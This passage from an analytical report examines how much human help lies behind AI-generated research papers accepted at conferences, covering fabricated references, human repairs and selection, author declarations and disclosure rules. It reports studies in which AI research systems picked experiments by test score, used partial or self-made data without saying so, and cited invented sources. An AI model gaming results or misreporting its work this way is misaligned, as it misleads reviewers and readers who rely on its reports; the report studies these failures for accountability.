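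The search found 295 papers with at least one false reference. The number rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, or 2.6% of that year's papers, and the share at EMNLP 2025 was 3.7%. These figures are lower bounds because the search covered only some of the references. In about two thirds of the 295 papers, the software flagged only one or two references, and a typical paper has about 39, so referees could easily miss them.

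False references also get through review in other fields and venues. Goldman (2026) reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that the company GPTZero had found false references in at least 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, although the conference had told its referees to look for them. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained untraceable references and estimated that 85% of the false references were still there.

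These numbers are a partial excuse for the companies. When Autoscience's staff corrected Carl's references in early 2025, they may not have changed any referee's mind, because the referees would probably have missed the errors. But anyone who reads the page will see question marks and missing figures. False references also matter much more now that ACL uses software to look for them.

A false reference doesn't prove that an AI system wrote the paper. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a paper that doesn't exist, which an author could have copied in good faith. They also found a wrong arXiv number that had spread to hundreds of later citations. When a paper has only a few such errors, they recommend asking for corrections rather than punishing the authors. The NeurIPS board told Goldman that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content.

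### Three kinds of repair

How much a human repair weakens the claim that a paper was fully AI-generated depends on what the repair changes, and the number of words changed is a poor guide. Repairs can be cosmetic, or they can change the paper's evidence or its substance.

A *cosmetic* repair changes only the layout, for example by moving a figure or narrowing a table that runs off the page. It hardly affects the claim that the paper was fully AI-generated, because a conference's typesetters or a simple script could do the same.

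An *evidential* repair, such as correcting a citation or redrawing a figure to make the result readable, changes what readers can check. Fixing a file path also counts if the main chart was missing, even though it takes only a moment, because a referee can't judge a result without seeing it. Redrawing a chart takes more judgement, since the person has to understand the result and decide how best to show it. Replacing an invented reference means finding a real paper that supports the sentence, and if there isn't one, the sentence must be deleted.

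Evidential repairs moderately weaken the autonomy claim because people helped make the case for research that the system may have done itself. Intology's staff made such repairs when they drew Zochi's figures, as did Autoscience's staff when they corrected Carl's references.

A *substantive* repair affects whether the findings are true. Examples include checking the code, rerunning an experiment and dropping an invalid result. These repairs weaken the autonomy claim most, because deciding whether to trust a result is a central part of research. They can also be the hardest to see. If a company checked ten papers, found invalid results in nine and submitted the tenth, it could truthfully say that nobody had edited the paper.

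So a statement that a paper needed only minor edits, like the one about Carl's full-length paper, covers at most the cosmetic and evidential repairs.

### What got through in the AI Scientist's accepted paper

Human filtering removed the most obvious faults from The AI Scientist's submissions, but the paper that scored above the threshold still had several less obvious ones, which Lu and colleagues describe in their own review of it.

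The most serious flaw was in the data. The system drew its training and test problems at random from the same source and didn't check for duplicates, so about 57% of the test problems also appeared in the training data. Because a network can answer those from memory, the test poorly measured how well it handled new combinations, the subject of the paper.

The overlap could have affected the paper's main finding that the training penalty didn't help. If the penalty had raised accuracy by ten percentage points on new problems and made no difference on familiar ones, the test would have shown a gain of only about four points. Lu and colleagues say only that the overlap could affect the reliability of the results.

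Sakana AI says it reviewed the code to make sure the results were reproducible. That check could easily miss the overlap, because an experiment with overlapping data still gives the same result every time. Neither of the two published referee reports mentions the overlap, and the referees would have needed the code to find it.

The paper also described its method unclearly. The system applied the penalty to the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each input symbol. Readers could easily think it applied the penalty to the hidden state, the network's running memory of the input so far.

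The referee who gave the paper its highest score, a 7, seems to have made this mistake. They summarised the method as penalising large changes in the hidden state and called "squeezing" the hidden representations an interesting idea, so they were partly judging an experiment that the system hadn't run.

The misattributed LSTM citation also got through, although it was visible in the paper. Software that looks for non-existent works wouldn't have caught it, because the 2016 work that the system cited is real. According to Zhao and colleagues, real references that don't support the attached claims are more common than invented ones and harder to detect.

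Lu and colleagues advise against taking the scientific content of the system's papers at face value and suggest treating the papers as hints of ideas to follow up. This is sensible, but it's hard to reconcile with using the acceptance as evidence of scientific quality.

### Selection by the machine

Research systems, like people, can make results look better than they are by how they choose among their experiments. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, for four ways this can happen. The Carnegie Mellon University team invented a task so that the underlying models couldn't have seen it before. The systems had to write programs that learned a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

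**Benchmark choice.** A benchmark is a standard test for comparing methods, and a system could make its method look better by choosing easy ones. The team offered 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, hid the difficulty levels, and asked each system to choose four. When the team showed The AI Scientist-v2 the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18% without those scores. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four datasets on the list, regardless of which ones they were.

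**Data leakage** happens when information from the test data gets into training. The team flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a method that had learned the rule perfectly could score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest leakage. The team found no leakage, but The AI Scientist-v2 scored above that limit in five of its 20 runs, including three perfect scores, because it had used only part of the data or made up its own. Its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

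**Metric misuse.** The team defined two equally valid measures of accuracy, corrupted the test data so that one looked worse than the other, and checked whether the systems reported only the better-looking one. They found no sign of deliberate misuse, but the systems' choices were fairly arbitrary. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist-v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs.

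**Post hoc selection.** Researchers normally use one set of data, the validation set, to choose between versions of a method and save the test set for a single final measurement. The team gave each system five completed experiments to choose from, then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and vice versa. The AI Scientist-v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterward. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

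Choosing which version of a method to report by its test score inflates results even if every number is real. Suppose a system tries 57 equally good versions, the most The AI Scientist could try in one run under its 2025 settings, and each has a true accuracy of 80%. On a test with 1,000 examples, chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best will score about 83%, and a paper that reports only that version will overstate its accuracy by about three points.

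People who choose among a system's experiments or manuscripts may be choosing from results the system has already picked for their lucky test scores. Unlike human selection, the system's selection doesn't weaken the autonomy claim, but it makes the findings less trustworthy. It probably did little to help the accepted workshop paper, which reported that its method had failed.

The team also tested how easily an auditor could detect the four failures. For each failure, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw, and asked a language model to identify those. The model judged each project once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

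| Failure | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did little better than guessing when given only the paper. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite slightly higher figures, which seem to come from the same audit, perhaps in a different version of the study.

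The auditor was a language model, so an expert referee might do better from the PDF. The team also inserted some of the flaws by hand, which may have made them easier or harder to find than natural ones. Even with all the files, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a flaw, about three quarters of the projects the auditor flagged would be sound.

### Should people leave the mistakes in?

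People who submit AI-generated papers have good reasons to check and correct them. FlowingData (2026) quotes arXiv's rule that every author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". ACL expects authors to confirm that every source they cite exists and is relevant. Autoscience and Intology followed good practice when they corrected references and verified code.

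Leaving the text unedited makes the experiment cleaner, but it also gives referees a paper with mistakes in it. Sakana AI's team could justify this because the organisers had agreed to the experiment and the team withdrew the papers, so the errors were never published. A company that wants its paper published can't justify it the same way.

The problem is claims that credit the system with work people did. Intology could have said that Zochi developed and tested a method and drafted a paper about it, and that the company's staff finished the paper and got it through review. That would still have been impressive, and it would have matched the company's own account better than the word "independently" does.

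## How much human work lies behind AI-authored papers accepted since mid-2025?

Papers by Carl, Zochi and The AI Scientist passed review in the first half of 2025. Models have improved since then, but it's hard to tell whether papers accepted later needed less human help. This is partly because the best-documented later acceptances come from conferences set up for AI-written papers, which choose papers differently from ordinary conferences.

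### What authors declared at Agents4Science

Stanford University and the company Together AI held Agents4Science, an online conference for AI-authored papers, in October 2025. Every paper had to list an AI system as its first author, though people could be co-authors. The conference required AI agents to do most of the research and writing, excluded papers that relied heavily on people's laboratory work, and had no rebuttal stage.

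*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' own account, reports that they received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models scored each of the other 253 from 1 to 6, and a human expert then read each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4. The organisers accepted 48 papers, or 19% of the complete submissions.

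A paper therefore had to score well with AI reviewers before any human expert reviewed it. On a six-point scale, scores from two of the AI reviewers, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, differed from the human experts' scores by about one point on average, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's differed by 2.73 points.

Authors had to declare AI's share of the work separately for the hypothesis, experimental design, data analysis and writing. The scale ran from A (at least 95% human) through B (mostly human) and C (mostly AI) to D (at least 95% AI).

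People did the most work at the start. According to an expert comment published by Scimex, a science news service, the share of submissions in category D, where AI did almost all the work, rose from under a third for the hypothesis to almost half for data analysis and over half for writing. Authors declared a D at all four stages in 23.3% of submissions. So at least seven in ten of the groups that left the hypothesis almost entirely to AI did the same for the other three stages.

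The papers with a D at every stage did worse than the others. The table gives approximate counts calculated from Bianchi and colleagues' percentages, which seem to cover 47 of the 48 accepted papers.

| Declared AI share | Complete submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% at every stage | 59 | 7 | 12% |
| Mostly AI at every stage, but below 95% at one or more | 85 | 19 | 22% |
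| Mostly human at one or more stages | 109 | 21 | 19% |

Bianchi and colleagues conclude that better work tended to involve more human help. The table supports a narrower claim: papers with almost no human help did worse than papers with some, but papers in which people did most of a stage did no better than papers in which AI led throughout. Even this claim is uncertain, because the first row has only seven acceptances, and a gap at least this large between that row and the rest would arise by chance more than one time in ten. Groups that left everything to AI may also have chosen less carefully which papers to submit.

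### What a declaration can show

These shares are the authors' own estimates, and it isn't obvious what they are percentages of. Someone could honestly declare a D after supplying one sentence that set the direction of the whole study, which is very little of the text or the working time but perhaps the most important decision.

The four stages also leave out selection. A group could have an agent write 20 papers, submit the best one, and declare a D at every stage without lying. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* describes similar selection in the same team's submission to Agents4Science, for which one author picked the best of six papers for each of three studies.

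Authors also had a reason to exaggerate AI's share of the work. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) argues that existing norms encourage researchers to hide or minimise AI's contributions, but this conference required AI to lead, so a group that admitted doing most of the work risked breaking the rules. Even so, in about 43% of the complete submissions, authors declared that people had done most of at least one stage, which suggests that many were trying to be accurate. The differences between stages are probably more reliable than the totals, since an author who overstates AI's share is likely to do so at every stage.

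Even when the AI share is high, the system may have needed help that people didn't give. Many authors reported invented references, overstated results and faulty code, and one wrote that the references had required "substantial human oversight". The organisers' software looked up every reference on the web and flagged at least one as possibly invented in about 56% of the complete submissions. Some flags may be false alarms, but many authors evidently hadn't checked their references carefully.

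Specialised research agents were also rare, used for only 16.7% of the accepted papers. Most authors used general models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude. In many of these projects, a person probably passed work from one step to the next, as Autoscience's staff did for Carl.

Outsiders can check some of this. Agents4Science's public table, *Paper Submissions*, has columns for each paper's declared scores and for an AI agent's audit of its code. An audit can show that the code doesn't do what the paper describes, but not who thought of the experiment.

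### Other venues, and a track that never opened

The first International Conference on AI Scientists, ICAIS 2025, reviewed AI-generated and human-written papers through the same process. Three AI reviewers assessed each paper, and a human expert made the final decision. *AiraXiv* (2026), which describes the platform that handled the submissions, reports that the conference accepted 26 of the 82 AI-generated papers (31.7%) and 16 of the 32 human-written ones (50%). A gap this large could arise by chance roughly one time in ten.

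Authors at ICAIS could resubmit their manuscripts, and the resubmitted versions generally got higher AI scores. The label "AI-generated" doesn't indicate whether the system or a person rewrote them.

The ALIFE 2026 paper made with The Agentic Scientist is a later acceptance at an ordinary conference, but people verified and edited it.

Better evidence might have come from a one-day workshop planned for the NeurIPS conference in December 2026, described on AutoResearch 2026's web page *Workshop on End-to-End Autonomous Scientific Research with Robot and AI Scientists* (2026). The organisers planned one track for research led by people, including joint work with AI, and another for research "primarily produced by AI agents, with or without human assistance". Authors would have had to name the system, disclose the human involvement and level of supervision, and supply a reproducible transcript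 with the logs, code and prompts.

The transcript would have been much more useful than a declared percentage, because readers could have counted the human prompts and seen what each one changed. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly told Undark that journals and conferences should audit the logs and code behind AI research. Readers still couldn't tell from transcripts of the submitted papers how many other papers a group had generated and discarded.

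The workshop seems to have remained a proposal. Its web page names no organisers and gives only tentative dates, and AutoResearch isn't on the preliminary list of 102 workshops that NeurIPS (2026) published in August, after receiving 454 valid proposals. The list does include the similarly named *Workshop for Autonomous Machine Learning Research* (NeurIPS, 2026), scheduled for 11 December in Sydney, but there is no sign that it uses the two tracks. AutoResearch has therefore produced no results to examine.

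### Running experiments on people

*Closing the empirical loop* has one of the clearest accounts of what people still did, although no journal or conference accepted the papers it describes. The company Explore Science worked with university psychologists to build a system that wrote three manuscripts about visual memory, mental rotation and mental imagery. All three used data from one online experiment with 288 participants. Each manuscript took about 17 hours and $114 of computing, excluding roughly $4,500 in payments to participants.

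People set narrow limits before the system began. They chose the field, supplied two established psychological tests and a questionnaire as a ready-made online experiment, and obtained ethics approval. The system then generated hypotheses, searched for earlier work, ranked its ideas in a tournament judged by several models, and picked the winner itself. In The AI Scientist's workshop experiment, people made that choice, though from a much wider range of ideas.

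The system calculated how many participants it needed and prepared a draft of the study on a recruitment website. The team then checked the settings and launched the study by hand, and two experimenters monitored messages from participants. The system could have launched the study with a single command, but the team added the manual step for ethical reasons.

The analysis then ran without help for about eight and a half hours per study and produced an average of nearly 7,700 lines of code. Afterwards, people chose among versions of the figures and tables and fixed awkward table formatting. The team also reran the analysis to confirm the numbers. They describe the choice of figures as cosmetic, and expert reviewers still found missing axis labels in the third manuscript.

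Sharing one dataset also left the third study with too few participants. The system calculated that the study needed 566, but only 277 had usable data. The study found only negligible relationships between memory precision and spatial reasoning, and the smaller sample makes that finding less certain.

The expert reviewers praised the statistics and the use of earlier research. They also found misrepresented theories, overconfident interpretations, and participant numbers that differed between parts of one paper. A careful co-author would probably have caught the inconsistent numbers before submission. The team reran the third study five times, starting after the choice of research question, and every run reached the same broad conclusions. This is good evidence that the conclusions were stable, but it doesn't show how often the system would write an acceptable paper.

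The team didn't put the manuscripts through standard peer review because, they say, all major scientific publishers require either human authors or a substantive intellectual contribution from human researchers, which makes fully autonomous work ineligible. They accept the main reason for this rule, that an identifiable person must answer for a paper's integrity and correct it if necessary. But they dispute the assumption that human-written papers always get better checking, since the quality of supervision varies widely between research groups.

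This argument is convenient for a company whose system's papers haven't passed peer review, but there is a real problem with using acceptances as evidence. If a venue requires a substantive human contribution, a paper that follows the rules can't demonstrate full autonomy unless the organisers agree to an exception, as ICBINB's did. People may also keep contributing to accepted papers after the systems can work without human help, only because the rules require it.

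### One system that claims more and one that claims less

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) makes a much stronger claim than most of these groups do. It describes a Google Cloud system that takes a research problem from a person and does everything else without human intervention, including answering criticism of its own papers in simulated peer review.

Nam and colleagues tested ScientistTwo on 107 problems from recent publications at leading venues. On the project's website, they report that it beat the best human result on 86, with an average improvement of 25.2% across all 107. Audits reproduced the reported scores and found no invented references among 1,814. The AI Scientist-v2 did far worse when Meng and colleagues reran its code.

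Two AI reviewers also rated ScientistTwo's papers above the average for papers accepted at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. In early 2025, by contrast, Lu and colleagues judged that none of their three workshop submissions met the standard of the main ICLR conference.

Human referees might give ScientistTwo's papers lower scores, though. One of the two AI reviewers, a Stanford system, gave them an average of 5.7 out of 10, but what appears to be the same system scored the FARS papers well above what their human reviewers gave them. People also still supplied the problems, each of which came with a published solution to beat. Improving on a known result is an achievement, but it doesn't involve deciding what is worth studying or how to measure success.

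Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026), a group at MIT, have a more modest aim. *pAI/MSc* describes their system for research on machine learning theory, which starts from a person's hypothesis. They want it to produce a serious draft with no more than ten "steers", meaning deliberate human interventions that change the direction, limits or scope of a run. They estimate that getting from a strong idea to a solid manuscript with existing tools often takes around a thousand prompts, if it can be done at all.

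The figure of ten steers is a target rather than a measured result. Abdelmoneum and colleagues say that stronger claims should wait for repeated tests that log every human intervention. Other people could check such a log, so it would be more informative than a declared percentage. But steers vary greatly in size, since a small change to the budget and a completely new research direction would each count as one. Checking a proof after the run, or picking the best of several drafts, wouldn't count at all.

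Abdelmoneum and colleagues also think people still have to judge whether an idea is new, choose strong methods to compare it with, check difficult mathematics, and decide whether an experiment answers the question. This list is from March 2026 and may already be partly outdated, especially for proofs that a computer can check. ScientistTwo, announced six months later, automates the comparisons and the experiments. Its results on 107 problems are good evidence that software can do much of this work when the goal is to beat a published score, but weaker evidence that it can do so in open-ended theory, where no such score exists.

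### Which kinds of help have shrunk?

The table sets the later acceptances beside the three systems that have no acceptance to report. A dash means the information is not known.

| System and venue | Papers generated | Submitted | Accepted | Stated human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many systems, Agents4Science 2025 | – | 315 | 48 | Declared by stage; at most 5% at every stage for about seven accepted papers |
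| Many systems, ICAIS 2025 | – | 82 AI-generated | 26 | – |
| The Agentic Scientist, ALIFE 2026 | – | – | 1 | Verified and edited the paper |
| Explore Science's system | 3, plus reruns | None | None | Supplied the tests, launched and monitored the experiment, chose figures, checked the analysis |
| ScientistTwo | 86 shown, from 107 problems | AI reviewers only | None | Supplied the problems |
| pAI/MSc | – | None claimed | None claimed | Supplies the hypothesis and up to ten steers (target) |

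Human help with writing has shrunk the most. In early 2025, Autoscience's staff had to help with the related-work section of Carl's first paper. By that autumn, more than half of the Agents4Science submissions reported that AI had done at least 95% of the writing. FARS later produced 166 papers without anyone intervening in a project while it ran.

People also have less need to correct references when the system can look them up. When Explore Science's team removed the component that retrieves published papers, their system invented six references on average, compared with none before. Many references at Agents4Science were flagged, probably because few authors there used systems built for research.

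Software also now does more of the work of choosing between ideas. FARS screened its own ideas, and Explore Science's system ranked and picked its own hypotheses. People still choose the field, tests or problem beforehand. This choice is easy to overlook because it may take only a few minutes, but it determines whether the system works on a question it can answer.

People still check whether results are right and take responsibility for them. Some of this work makes up for weaknesses in the systems, such as their trouble with figures. Other work, like Explore Science's manual launch, would remain even if the systems were flawless, because ethics rules and publishers require someone to be accountable. A count of human actions should separate the two, since only the first is evidence of what a system can't do.

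We have too little evidence to say whether people select less among finished papers than they used to. The AI Scientist team reported that it chose its three submissions from 37 write-ups, but no comparable count has been published for the later acceptances. We also have little evidence about rebuttals. Agents4Science had none, and ScientistTwo's practice against simulated referees may not prepare it for real ones.

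The detailed declarations from Agents4Science are also more than a year old. Submissions closed in September 2025, when GPT-5 was among the newest models. No conference has published comparable declarations for papers written with the models of late 2026, so nobody can yet measure how much the declared human share has fallen.

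## What must authors disclose, and what would a complete account contain?

Agents4Science is unusual because it asked authors how much of the work people did. Most groups that announce an AI-generated paper decide for themselves what to reveal about human help, and others leave out some of those details when they repeat the story.

### How qualifications get lost

The claim about The AI Scientist's workshop paper grew stronger as it moved from the scientific paper to the press. Lu and colleagues wrote that they had "manually filtered" the system's outputs. Sakana AI called the papers "unedited", and Scientific American then described one as written "without human involvement". Lu and colleagues do report how many ideas and manuscripts were discarded, but only about 70 pages into the long version of their paper.

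The last step matters most because it turns a true statement about the text into a false one about the whole process. UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) similarly quotes a statement that AI went through the entire research process "on its own". Lu and colleagues had already broadened the claim about peer review within the scientific paper. In the abstract, they write that the manuscript passed "the first round of peer review", but in the main text they write that it passed a standard peer-review process. In July, Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) repeated the broader claim, describing the paper as "clearing formal academic scrutiny".

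There is no evidence that anyone meant to mislead. A news story has room for a sentence or two about method, and few reporters will read 70 pages into a technical document. The same Scientific American article does mention that people verified Zochi's results and dealt with its reviewers, which Intology had said in its announcement. So news coverage seems more likely to include qualifications if a company puts them in the announcement.

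The article also gives Jeff Clune's estimate that the paper cost about $140 and took at most 15 hours, and compares this with a graduate student's semester. But the team ran 30 experiments to get its three submissions. If each experiment cost as much and took as long, the total was about $4,200 and up to 450 hours of computing, plus the time staff spent choosing among the results.

Later accounts can also exaggerate human help. AI News reported only that people helped with Carl's related-work section, but Sakana AI said that people wrote it, and Lu and colleagues' paper repeats this overstatement.

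Acceptances also have a commercial use. Buntz opened his report on Autoscience's $14 million funding round with the company's claim to be first. He mentioned that the acceptances were at workshops but didn't say what staff had done for the papers. We don't know how much the claim mattered to investors, who could also consider a silver medal in a machine learning competition with 3,300 teams.

In the same report, Autoscience's founder, Eliot Cowan, describes selection as an advantage of the product, saying it is very useful to have 100 systems work on the same goal and to take "the best of the results that come out". This makes sense for a customer who wants one good model and can measure which is best. He doesn't say whether the company chose Carl's papers this way, but if it did, readers would need to know about the results it didn't choose.

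### What do conferences ask?

The rules at major machine learning conferences mainly cover AI help with human research. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) lets authors use any tool to prepare and write a paper. They must describe their use of language models or agents if it is an "important, original, or non-standard" part of the method, but they needn't mention help with editing or basic coding. They are responsible for all the content, and an AI system can't be an author.

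A company that submitted an AI-generated paper under these rules would have to name people as its authors, and would probably have to describe the system because it is an unusual part of the method. But the rules don't require the company to disclose how many drafts it discarded, what people corrected, or who wrote the rebuttal.

ICLR's main conference is stricter. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that it doesn't allow purely AI-written papers and that authors must state how they used AI. Sui also admitted that conferences usually can't detect AI contributions reliably. ACL's check for false references, described earlier, tests whether authors verified their sources, but it also doesn't show how much of the work humans did.

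Some NeurIPS rules affect selection. Authors may not submit several very similar papers in the hope that one gets in, or send the same work to another archival venue while NeurIPS is reviewing it. These rules protect referees, but they also force a group with 24 drafts of one project to choose among them in private. NeurIPS also tells referees not to look for a paper's earlier reviews, so they usually won't know if other venues have rejected it.

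### How one NeurIPS track enforced its rule

NeurIPS enforced a limit on AI writing in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes the rule: authors could use AI in their research, but people had to write most of the paper, and AI could do only copy-editing and similar minor work on the main text. The chairs argued that AI-generated text shifts the work of checking it from authors to referees.

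The chairs screened the submissions with Pangram, a program that estimates whether a passage is AI-generated. It gave 28% of the papers its maximum score. The chairs worried that a little AI text could cause a whole passage of about 300 words to be classified as AI-generated, so they repeated the analysis with passages of about 100 words. They then rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review and asked for evidence that another 123 had followed the rule. The 178 included 22 papers with lower scores whose authors had denied using AI or hadn't declared it.

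This was a search for AI work in papers presented as human. Nobody checks papers presented as AI-generated for human work, and a program like Pangram would be little help. The chairs tested it on several kinds of writing and report that it flagged the clearly forbidden kinds, including AI text with minor human edits. It therefore can't be relied on to tell an untouched AI paper from a lightly edited one. It also can't detect selection, because choosing one of 24 manuscripts doesn't change any of them.

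The evidence the chairs requested would be more useful. Authors had to share the paper's version history and identify the versions from before the AI edits, just after the largest ones, and at submission. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its edits. The chairs expect such audit trails to become standard. A company claiming that an AI wrote a paper could similarly show what people changed by publishing the system's raw output beside the submitted version.

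### What a complete account would contain

An audit trail covers only one paper, so a complete account must also cover the papers that nobody submitted. The table lists what such an account should contain, the claims each item helps to test, and what Lu and colleagues have published about the workshop experiment.

| Item | Claims it helps to test | Published for The AI Scientist's workshop papers |
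|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas, runs and write-ups | Reliability | Yes |
| Selection rule, and whether people fixed it in advance | Reliability, autonomy | Criteria for each filter, but not how people ranked what passed or when they set the criteria |
| All prompts and supplied data | Possibility, autonomy | Prompts, and the source of the data for the pest paper |
| Edits between the system's output and the submission | Possibility, autonomy | A statement that there were none |
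| Human hours at each stage | Autonomy | No |
| Every venue tried | Reliability | Yes, only one |
| Who wrote the rebuttal | Possibility, autonomy | Not applicable |

The best example of a full count comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and AI companies have announced solutions to several. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) point out that people tend to report only successes. They ran Google DeepMind's system Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems that a public database then listed as open, and published the results for the whole set.

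From 700 problems, Aletheia returned 212 answers that it marked as potentially correct. Experts could judge 200 of these and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős intended. Nine of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, which left four new full or partial solutions. The success rate is 6.5% of the judged answers, 1.9% of all 700 problems, or 0.6% of all 700 if only new results count. All three rates are correct, and readers can choose between them only because the team published the counts. The rates are out of date because the team used a November 2025 model that was much weaker than its successor two months later.

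The selection rule needs a date because a team can otherwise change it after seeing the results. "We submitted the manuscript with the highest automated score" is strong evidence if the team registered that rule before the run, but much weaker if it tried several rules and reported the one that picked a good paper.

Even the claim that the system can write an acceptable paper can depend on what the prompts contain. If a prompt contains the hypothesis and the experimental design, the paper shows only that the system can carry out someone else's idea.

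Authors who report the hours people spent on a paper should also list the decisions those people made. A quick choice can determine the whole study without being apparent from the hours or from the contribution shares declared at Agents4Science. Hours are still worth reporting because they show how much supervision each paper needs, which limits how many papers a company could produce responsibly.

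The list of venues matters because each submission is another chance of acceptance. A paper with a 30% chance at each of five similar workshops has an 83% chance of getting into at least one, if their decisions are independent.

An account this detailed could bias referees if they saw it before judging the paper. Sakana AI raised this problem in 2025, asking whether the science should be judged on its merits before anyone reveals that an AI produced it. Authors could give the account to the organisers in a sealed file to open after the decision.

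### Schemes for grading autonomy

Several groups have proposed summarising such details as a level of autonomy. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* has six levels, from 0, where AI is an ordinary tool, to 5, where it finds important problems and pursues them without human intervention. The AI Scientist seems to fit level 4, where a system forms hypotheses, runs experiments and reports conclusions within a broad field that people have chosen. But *AutoResearch AI*, which has five levels from 0 to 4, puts the same system at level 2 because people still decide whether to accept its results.

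*The Agentic Researcher* (2026) sets a lower top level, at which a person still supplies the research idea and a plan, and later checks the results and decides which deserve publication. "Level 4" could mean very different things under this scheme and the six-level one, so a company's claim to have reached a level is uninformative unless the company names the scale.

A single level also hides differences between stages of the work. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted research in information theory, considers separately who posed the question, found the solution, checked it and explained it. In the cases it covers, people still formulated or chose the important questions, while AI's part in solving them varied a lot. It recommends disclosing AI's role at every stage and describing the human and AI parts of a paper separately.

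The most developed scheme is probably the one by Feng and colleagues, who grade autonomy and mathematical significance separately. A result can be primarily human, a collaboration or essentially autonomous, and its significance can range from negligible to a landmark breakthrough. They rate all four of their new Erdős results as essentially autonomous, but rate the novelty of three as negligible and of one as minor. Announcing only the autonomy rating would make these results sound far more important.

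Even this scheme depends on what people count as the work. Feng and colleagues describe one of their papers as having "no human intervention", yet they say people wrote the final versions of all the papers, because only people can take responsibility for them. The phrase refers to the mathematics, so a machine learning company that used it in the same way could have its staff rewrite the whole manuscript and still claim no human intervention.

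They also propose a *human–AI interaction card* to make such details visible. The card lists in order what people gave the system and what it returned, with a link to the full prompts and outputs. Here is one for The AI Scientist's successful paper, based on Lu and colleagues' counts.

| Step | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People | Supplied the workshop's theme and writing advice suited to it |
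| 2 | System | Proposed 25 ideas |
| 3 | People | Chose the idea for this paper |
| 4 | System | Ran eight experiments on it |
| 5 | People | Chose one experiment |
| 6 | System | Wrote 24 manuscripts |
| 7 | People | Chose one manuscript and submitted it |

The order of steps 5 and 6 is a guess, since the team may have written up several experiments before choosing. Still, the card's seven lines show a human choice after every stage, which the word "unedited" leaves out.

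A card can also leave out selection. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) includes a card for its attempt at First Proof, ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. The card lists two human steps, pasting in the problems and supplying a standard prompt for checking the answers. But the team also ran two versions of Aletheia and used its expertise to choose a preferred solution to each problem. By the majority view of the experts the team consulted, one version solved four problems, the other solved five, and the preferred solutions solved six.

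The team discloses all of this in the text and warns that expert selection among attempts offers a "potentially huge performance advantage". Two attempts added only one or two problems here, but the card would look the same with 200. An interaction card should therefore list the number of attempts and who chose among them.

### A study that could test all three claims

First Proof is now a good model for a stricter test. Its first batch of problems had no enforced rules, and the organisers didn't grade the answers. They made *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) a formal benchmark. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that four systems had 24 hours, that nobody could interact with them after entering the problems, and that two or three referees judged each answer. One system returned nothing for one problem, and that paper's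 comparison still counts the problem against it.

In a similar study of AI-generated papers, the developers would freeze the system before any experiment runs and register their prompts, the number of runs and the rule for choosing papers. An independent group would set the topics and reveal them only at the start, so that nobody could practice on them. The system would then write, say, 400 papers in 80 groups of five, each group on one topic. A run that produced no paper would count as a rejection.

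Nobody should remove weak ideas before the system tests them. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) cites a study in which judges rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than experts' ideas, and a follow-up in which the advantage disappeared once people carried the ideas out. How good an idea looks beforehand may therefore be a poor guide to the quality of the finished research.

From each group of five, the organisers would draw one paper at random, people would pick the one they thought best, and the system would make its own pick. An editor would copy each randomly drawn paper, fix the copy's layout, figures and citations but not the science, and log every change and the time it took. Different referees would judge the untouched and repaired versions.

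The acceptance rate of the random, untouched papers would test the reliability claim, and any acceptance among them would support the possibility claim. Comparing them with the repaired copies and the human picks would show how much editing and selection help, respectively. If the system's own picks did as well as the human picks, that would be strong evidence of autonomy, because the system would not need people to choose for it.

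The study also needs human-written papers on the same topics, reviewed by the same referees. The referees would know that some papers came from an AI, but not which ones. Human authors choose what to submit, so the fairest comparison is between their papers and the ones the system picked. Referees would score each paper from the PDF alone, then score it again after seeing the code and logs, which would show how many problems a normal review misses.

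With 80 papers in each set, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 20% to 40%. Based on the earlier calculation, I would expect roughly that gain from choosing the best of five with moderate judgement.

### Burden, cost and secrecy

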